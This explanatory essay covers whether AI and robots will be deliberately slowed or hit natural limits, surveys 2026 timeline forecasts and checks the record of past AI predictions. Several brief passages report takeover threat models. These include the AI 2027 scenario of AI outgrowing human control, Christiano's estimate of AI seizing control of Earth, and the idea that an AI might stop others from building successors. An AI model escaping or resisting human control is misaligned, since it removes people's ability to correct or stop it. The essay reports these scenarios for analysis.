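# Will advanced AI and robotics be deliberately blocked, or slowed by limits of their own?

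## What would it mean for AI and robots to be blocked, slowed or capped?

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that handle many kinds of task. The main examples today are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, and the agents that companies build on them to carry out long jobs on a computer. Robotics is the older field of building machines that act in the physical world, and it increasingly relies on the same learning methods. Most forecasters in both fields assume that capability will keep rising as it has so far, and try to estimate how fast. They also assume that nobody will stop the work and that it will not run into a limit, such as a shortage of electricity or a ceiling on what the methods can do.

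Either assumption could fail, and people who argue about whether AI "can be stopped" often have different failures in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the next sentence called for slowing it down. The position is consistent, but only if stopping and slowing have different consequences.

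### Three outcomes and some arithmetic

A block means that all the actors able to pursue a capability stop developing or using it for years. This condition is hard to meet, because one company's withdrawal or one country's ban is not a block if others carry on. A slowdown means that the same capability arrives later than it otherwise would have. A cap is a level of capability or deployment that nobody passes for a long time, whether because of a rule or a natural limit; below that level, work and use go on as before. A moratorium is a formal and usually temporary ban on an activity such as training large models or building data centres. It can produce any of these outcomes or none, depending on who obeys it and for how long.

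A made-up example shows how much they differ. Suppose a single score measures some capability (real capabilities are messier), and that it is 1 on 1 January 2027 and doubles every year. If the level people care about is 16, the score reaches it after four doublings, on 1 January 2031. In general, a score that starts at 1 and doubles *g* times a year takes log₂(*C*)/*g* years to reach *C*.

| Case | What changes | Date the score reaches 16 |
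|---|---|---|
| No interference | Nothing | 1 January 2031 |
| Six-week delay | All work stops for 42 days, then resumes at the old rate | 12 February 2031 |
| Halved growth rate | The score doubles every two years | 1 January 2035 |
| Ceiling at 8 | Normal growth until 1 January 2030, then none | Not while the ceiling holds |

The six-week delay postpones every score by six weeks, however high the target. Halving the rate causes a delay that grows with the target. A score of 1,024 needs ten doublings, so it would slip from 2037 to 2047, while the six-week delay would move it only to February 2037. The ceiling blocks scores above it without delaying the rest, so it would address worries about what a system scoring 16 can do, but not worries about one scoring 8.

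"Halve the growth rate" is also ambiguous. In the table, it means doubling the doubling time. It could also reasonably mean cutting yearly growth from 100% to 50%, in which case the score reaches 16 in November 2033, more than a year sooner than in the table.

The table's rows have real counterparts. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the table assumes that every developer stops. If only one stops, the world gets the capability later only if that developer would have been first, and the delay is at most its lead over the next developer. For example, if a company with a three-week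 lead waits six weeks, the capability arrives three weeks later.

The same story reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, halving the current rate would restore roughly the pace of late 2025.

Amodei calls for pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes, "Progress will still seem fast." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems behave as intended. In the worked example, developers working at half speed need two years to gain one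 extra year, and four years to gain two.

Not everyone thinks a slowdown is the right thing to ask for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50 (a figure Häggström revised to 85 after the second essay), when the only sane course is to stop the car. The disagreement is partly about whether extra time would let developers find out where the danger lies. If it would, a slowdown is worth a good deal. Otherwise, a slowdown only delays the disaster, and a block or a cap is needed.

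Amodei's proposals include something like a cap. WPXI quotes him as wanting to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment" of models past certain capability thresholds when safety and security have not improved to match. Although he uses the word "blocking", this is a conditional cap, which would amount to a slowdown if developers met the condition within a year but would stay in place if they never did.

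### Limits that nobody chose

All of those are proposals for deliberate intervention, meaning an act by a government, company, court, union or electorate that is meant to stop, delay or limit a technology. But the curve in the last row of the table would look the same if no one had intended it. One possible unintended cause is the "data wall". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, defines this in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the point where models stop improving much because developers have largely used up the available training data.

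A more extreme example starts from a forecast of runaway growth by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers doing the research on faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the machines are faster, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this as an instructive toy model and explains that it requires growth to compound infinitely many times in a finite period. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but long before then, growth would be limited by how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips, especially one that needs a new manufacturing method.

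Knowing whether a limit was imposed deliberately helps predict how long it will last and whom it will affect, even when either kind would slow progress equally. A legislature can repeal a cap it imposed, and a rival country can ignore it. A shortage of data affects every developer at once, but it ends if someone finds a method that needs less. Some limits can have either origin. A data centre may lack power because the region has none to spare, or because a council refused permission for a power line.

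### Where a technology can be stopped

A deliberate intervention must target research and training, infrastructure, or use. These correspond closely to the USCC's division of the AI industry into models, infrastructure and applications.

Limits at the research and training stage usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Regulators who want a measurable trigger often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Anthropic's six-week delay applied at this stage, as would a law against training above some threshold. The main attraction of intervening here is that the capability does not exist yet, but the intervention has to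 reach every developer able to do the training.

Infrastructure means chips, power and above all data centres, the large buildings full of specialised chips and servers where companies train and run models. Parts of the supply chain depend on very few firms. The USCC notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Whoever controls the export of those machines can restrict developers worldwide, including those to whom no domestic law on training could apply.

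The last stage at which AI and robots can be limited is their use. A rule that bars hospitals from letting software diagnose patients, or a union contract that keeps a machine off a dock, restricts what people do with a capability but doesn't remove it. Such limits usually cap deployment in one place while the underlying technology keeps improving elsewhere.

Robots pass through the same stages, with factories and parts suppliers added to the infrastructure. Humanoid robots, which get the most attention, are roughly human-shaped machines meant to work in places built for people. The USCC classes them as "embodied AI", a category that also includes self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots.

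### Chalmers's "absent defeaters"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, will follow within decades of that. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops it, which gave a precise form to the question of whether anything will stop advanced AI.

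Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops people or machines from building intelligent systems they are able to build. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would amount to little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A limit on the capacity itself therefore does not count as a defeater. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began. In the terms used above, this is a natural cap. Chalmers calls it a "structural obstacle", and it would make one of his premises false. He also allows for "correlation obstacles", where an ability that can improve itself, such as programming, grows without improving the abilities people care about, such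 as science.

Defeaters proper are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as resource shortages or disasters like nuclear war. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, and active prevention, where somebody stops them, perhaps by "legal, financial, and military means". Both can apply to machines as well as people, since an advanced AI might decline to create its successor or keep others from doing so. Chalmers admits that the border between a defeater and a lack of capacity is sometimes blurry. A resource limit, for example, could count as bad circumstances or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

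He classed deliberate intervention as a motivational defeater. He thought this kind of defeater the most likely, though he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters at all, and he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. One reason, given in a footnote, came from a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, where the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI because that would only raise the chance of a foreign power getting it first. In 2026, Amodei argued against a pause partly for nearly the same reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

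The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took a similar view in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), calling disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". He wrote that resisting technology or market forces is politically very difficult but not impossible, and gave the slow climate change talks as an example. He expected preventing faster computers to be even harder than preventing AI research.

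Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), turned considerations like these into a checklist. They named four "speed bumps" on the way to AI:

- an end to Moore's law, the long run of regular doublings in what a chip can hold
- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, as each discovery takes more effort than the last
- societal collapse
- disinclination, under which they also put active prevention

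Muehlhauser and Salamon set seven accelerators against these speed bumps: more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, accelerated science, economic incentive and first-mover incentives. Only the last speed bump, disinclination, is deliberate, and the last two accelerators are motives that work directly against it. They cite Chalmers and Hutter as saying that disinclination is the likeliest speed bump, but leave out Hutter's qualifier "not very", which makes the prospect sound better supported than it was.

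None of these writers gives a numerical probability for defeaters. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) observed that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Responding to his critics in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers said he was content with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. His restated list of motivational defeaters mentions disinterest and a decision not to create successors, but no longer mentions active prevention. Later critics have mostly challenged other parts of the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the criticism into doubts about growth assumptions, proposed bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how people present the risks, with no separate category for deliberate prevention.

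### Why robots may get a different answer

Chalmers was writing about intelligence, but a robot also needs a body, which changes what an intervention can reach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough storage can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies. The USCC reports that by the end of 2025 the site Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because a competitor can query a closed model repeatedly and train another model on its answers, although the new model is usually weaker than the original. A block on a software capability therefore has to take effect before release or work through the chips and data centres that the copies run on.

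A local cap is much easier to impose on robots than on software. Somebody has to make each robot, sell it, insure it and get permission to run it among people, and an official or a union can refuse at any of those steps. Inspectors can also count robots. The software that drives them copies freely, so a breakthrough in one laboratory could in principle improve every compatible robot overnight, but it can't do physical work where there are no robots. A worldwide block is still not easy, because a city that keeps driverless cars off its streets has no say over other cities. Robots are also more exposed to limits that nobody chose, since each one needs its own motors, batteries and factory time.

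## What do forecasters now expect of AI and of robots?

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought forward their dates for very capable AI, some by years. One group now thinks AI will probably take over AI research during 2027, while a well-known doubter still expects work to be fully automated around 2040. The veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands until after 2036. Most of the shorter AI forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows the work down.

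### The short forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon outgrows human control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors agree on the 2027 forecast. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028.

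METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled moved them most. METR attributes the doubling mainly to AI doing part of the research. The group calculates that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November.

The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

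- It extended the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of picking promising ideas, in a straight line. This gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty.
- Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research work AI does at various levels of independence. Extending that gives late 2027.
- Extrapolating staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
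- It also ran its old model again, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new 1.7-fold estimate. Half of those reach the milestone by February 2027.

The February date deserves the least weight. Under the model's most aggressive settings, fewer than one in 25 simulated futures showed a speed-up that large. The model had also just made a badly wrong prediction, and the group has only tentative ideas about why. The other methods don't have these problems, but much of the evidence comes from one company, so their rough agreement counts for less than it would if the methods were independent.

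The group's dates have also moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 it pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. After METR's report came out, Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in response, and it could easily move again.

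Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave similar warnings that month. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as putting "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He describes superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

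His lectures also contain a different forecast. In the transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems are in charge of Earth as humans are today and nobody can stop them. He puts the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. So the takeover forecast, unlike the one-in-three figure, already allows for some intervention. He adds that he has no quantitative model or set of similar past cases to base a number on.

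Christiano doesn't expect AI to stall by itself any time soon. He told an audience that the current pace cannot last indefinitely but that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years, and he thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has been less definite than some retellings suggest. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She is describing where a trend leads, and with "naively" she warns against trusting it. She is firmer about the present. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

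These forecasters are closely connected. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR's report was the most influential new evidence for the whole group. Three alarming forecasts that all rely on one report are weaker evidence than three separate findings, particularly since Anthropic redacted the report's most important data.

Mowshowitz, who shares most of the group's worries, is a little more cautious about dates. In a round-up of the November updates, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows the work, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

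### Those who expect slower change

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo late in the month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the host, Patel (2026), says Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

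Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems find ways to get more out of both. This produces better systems, which repeat the process. If the loop runs for long enough before it stalls, ten years of progress could fit into six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it, and gives it a 10–20% chance over three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly.

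Other doubters point to how AI performs in ordinary work. METR's best-known chart tracks how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on such charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the forecasts predicted. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

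OpenAI also published an estimate of how much AI speeds up its own progress. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase on a measure similar to METR's main one, although many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI resources a day. Critics quoted by the magazine add that recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue.

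This evidence lowers the odds of an explosion in 2027. But Naam's trend covers only four months, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same kind of detail. The two sets of findings are also compatible, since progress on well-specified tests can double while messy work improves slowly. The forecasts depend on whether AI research is more like the well-specified tests or the messy work.

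Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a much wider range of dates. His post *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could bring the date forward, while a shortage of computing power from about 2028, or AI's trouble learning on the job, could delay it. He leaves some room for dates after 2045, partly because the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, seem to think them possible. He does not list a deliberate halt among his reasons for a later date.

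| Forecaster | Event | Probability or median | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI can replace all human AI researchers | "Likely" in 2027 | Yes |
| Same | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Not restated |
| Christiano, quoted by thezvi, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Yes |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | No |
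| Mowshowitz, as thezvi, November 2026 | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | In effect, yes |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel, 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | In effect, yes |
| Erdil, in Patel, 27 November 2026 | Same | About 20% before 2029 | Not stated |
| Same | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not stated |
| Astral Codex Ten, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Not stated |

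The last column matters because a conditional forecast applies only if its condition holds. If there were a 20% chance (an invented number) of a slowdown strong enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, Christiano's one in three would become an overall probability of 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%. Someone who thinks a slowdown is much more likely could agree with Christiano about the technology and still consider superintelligence in 2027 very unlikely.

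### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

Kokotajlo puts automated AI research in 2027, and Erdil puts full automation in 2040. These are very different events, so the 13-year gap between the dates doesn't measure how much the two forecasters disagree.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned in April that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own definition of full automation of AI research was that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She also described three thresholds:

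- Adequacy: AI can make some progress with no humans at all, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: getting rid of the people would speed things up, as in chess, where a human partner is now dead weight.

In April, Cotra expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and thought parity could follow a couple of years later. The same view of the technology therefore gives a forecast of about two years or about four, depending on the threshold.

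Erdil's two answers allow a rough estimate of the larger gap. To compare him with Kokotajlo, we need his median date for AI that beats any human expert, which is close to AI that can do all desk work. He gives about a 20% chance of this before 2029, roughly 2.1 years after the debate. If the yearly chance is constant, it is about 10%, because a 90% chance each year of it not happening compounds to about 80% over 2.1 years. At that rate, the probability reaches 50% after about six and a half years, in mid-2033.

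Kokotajlo's median date for automating desk work is no later than the end of 2028 and Erdil's is about mid-2033, so they disagree by four or five years about the same event. The remaining seven or so years before 2040 separate desk work from full automation, which, taken at face value, includes physical work. Comparing different events therefore accounts for about 60% of the roughly 11 years between the end of 2028 and 2040. Starting from 2027 adds another year or two, the time between automating AI research and automating desk work in general.

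The result is sensitive to the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. Erdil gave a range of 10% to 20% for a software-only singularity. If the 20% covered three years, his median for desk work would be early 2036, and definitions would explain only about a third of the gap. Using 10% instead would push the median past 2040. A median that late makes no sense if full automation requires AI of this kind, so the yearly chance would have to rise over time. Even so, on any reasonable version of the calculation, the difference between the events being forecast accounts for years of the apparent disagreement.

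Another ambiguity is between what AI could do and what people use it for. Alexander separately estimates the time between AI being *able* to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI *doing* half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Adding the ten-year median to his 2034 forecast gives roughly 2044, though medians don't strictly add. Journalists could report either year as his forecast for AI doing office work.

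### Robots

Full automation needs machines that can do physical work, and forecasts about those start from a much lower base. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the chief executive of a humanoid robot company has promised robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories between 2012 and 2018, and he says nobody else has put humanoids to real work at scale. Keeping the promise would require more than a thousand times as many robots as Rethink delivered, within about four years.

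Some leaders of humanoid companies, though, have tried to calm expectations, according to a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* story that Brooks cites. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, called humanoids the right idea but compared them to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that flopped in the 1990s.

Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, predicts that in the decade up to 1 January 2036 the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands". He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people over the same period unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical system.

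He argues that companies working on robot dexterity are collecting the wrong data and trying to teach robots the wrong thing, and he is confident that both points will hold for at least ten years. He also argues, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. The robots in company videos mostly pinch objects, very slowly, while people routinely pick up things they can't see or handle several small objects in one hand.

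Brooks estimates that the danger from a walking robot grows with roughly the cube of its weight, so a robot half as heavy would be about an eighth as dangerous. Many makers are building lighter machines, but these can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, and elder care is one of the main reasons people give for wanting humanoids. An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem either, because on most industrial robots it cuts power to the motors, which could make a balancing robot fall on someone.

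Brooks wrote this at the start of 2026, when, by his account, humanoids ran for minutes on a battery and couldn't get up after a fall. Those faults could be fixed quickly without disproving his forecast. He expects that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. This prediction is hard to score because he sets no test for a robot hand to pass.

Erdil's forecast is easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He doubts there will be an intelligence explosion but is optimistic about robots in the near term. Both he and Brooks could be right, because a robot could fold laundry well and still be very bad at most of what hands do. But if robots are still very slow at folding laundry in a year, Brooks's view will look considerably stronger.

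Sales figures will also be unreliable evidence. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to broaden, first to include machines with wheels for feet, then machines with one arm or three, many with simple two-fingered grippers. If he is right, manufacturers could meet large production targets without selling the general-purpose walking helper that made those targets exciting.

He thinks the meaning of "self-driving car" has already changed in the same way, from a car anyone could own to a taxi service. He predicts that the technology's future in the United States depends first on Google's Waymo and then on Amazon's Zoox, and that "no one else matters". If both fail, he expects the effort there to end. He thinks Waymo could succeed but gives no probability, and says the measure to watch is how often humans have to intervene, because that will determine whether the business makes money.

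A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why. Waymo's cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked intersections until the company paused its service in the area. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they need confirmation less often. Brooks also wonders whether the cost of extra police and firefighters to deal with stranded cars could ruin the business, or whether residents will get angry enough to shut the services down through politics.

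## How accurate have past forecasts been?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s and for driverless cars for well over a decade, and many of those dates have passed. The accuracy of these forecasts depends a good deal on what they were about and who made them.

### Human-level AI, always twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it.

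Other published forecasts followed the same pattern. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala) examined 95 predictions in 2012 and found that they most often put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whatever year that was. Most of these forecasts have to be wrong, since "twenty years" meant 1985 in a forecast written in 1965 and 2010 in one written in 1990. There were also extreme outliers. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) left one off a chart because it gave the year 3012.

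Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates for AI looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this mistaken finding to a badly built and misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Their study is decent evidence that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, but not that experts know no more than anyone else about when it will arrive.

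The people who publish dates may also be unusually optimistic. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s reached about ten times as many people as had made the known public predictions before 1980. Most respondents correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Case studies are also selective. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed five predictions, including those in the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference and in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but they were chosen for their fame, so they can't yield a success rate.

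### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because many people answer the same question at the same time. They also cover narrow milestones, whose predicted dates arrive sooner than those for human-level AI.

In a 2016 survey, the first in a series, AI researchers gave even odds that within about six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker. Years after that date, robots still can't do this. The researchers also expected AI to take more than thirty years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils.

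In 2019 another team put similar questions to 296 researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for many milestones, including assembling any Lego set and composing a Top 40 song, but nearly the same dates for human-level machine intelligence. Earlier milestones might be expected to bring human-level machine intelligence forward too, so presumably few respondents based one forecast on the other.

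A few years later, the overall forecast did jump to a much earlier date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Their combined forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. They also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can now do both, so these forecasts look reasonable, though one case can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. The paper warns that experts in AI may have no particular skill at forecasting.

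### The 2022 tournament

A better test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

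The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI. AI reached Olympiad gold in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening so early, and the experts 8.6%. Both also gave low odds to the results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

The Brier score measures how bad such forecasts are. For each question, take the forecast probability and subtract it from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' penalty is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955. Treating all four results as yes-or-no events gives:

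| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25.0% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | **0.819** | | **0.584** |

Both groups did much worse than someone answering 50% every time. But this is a harsh test because all four events happened, so anyone answering 100% every time would have gotten a perfect score.

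Suppose the list also had sixteen questions about things that didn't happen, and superforecasters gave each 5% while experts gave 25% (invented numbers). Over all twenty questions, the superforecasters would score 0.166 and the experts 0.167. The experts' greater readiness to expect change would improve their score on the AI questions and worsen it by about as much on the other sixteen.

Something like this may have happened in the real tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide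 from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events, and those events didn't happen. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the "current trend" rule.

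Forecasts of Olympiad gold got better as the date approached. By March 2025, the median of 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, about eight months away. That question required a publicly available model, so the event it covers isn't quite the same as any AI winning gold.

### Forecasting one year ahead

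People who follow AI closely did better over a short period. At the start of 2025, 421 of them forecast that year's progress in a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
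| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They were much more accurate than the tournament's, but the forecasters were predicting one year ahead instead of three, and they were not a random sample. Most joined through posts on X and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

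The forecasters were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, though Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure they would have predicted about $19 billion at most.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing how long events took in reality with how long they took in the story. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, roughly a third of the scenario's speed. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

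AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, an event predicted for January 2027, 21 months after *AI 2027* was published, would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. That error of under a year is much smaller than Simon's. The worst miss was on SWE-Bench Verified, where *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

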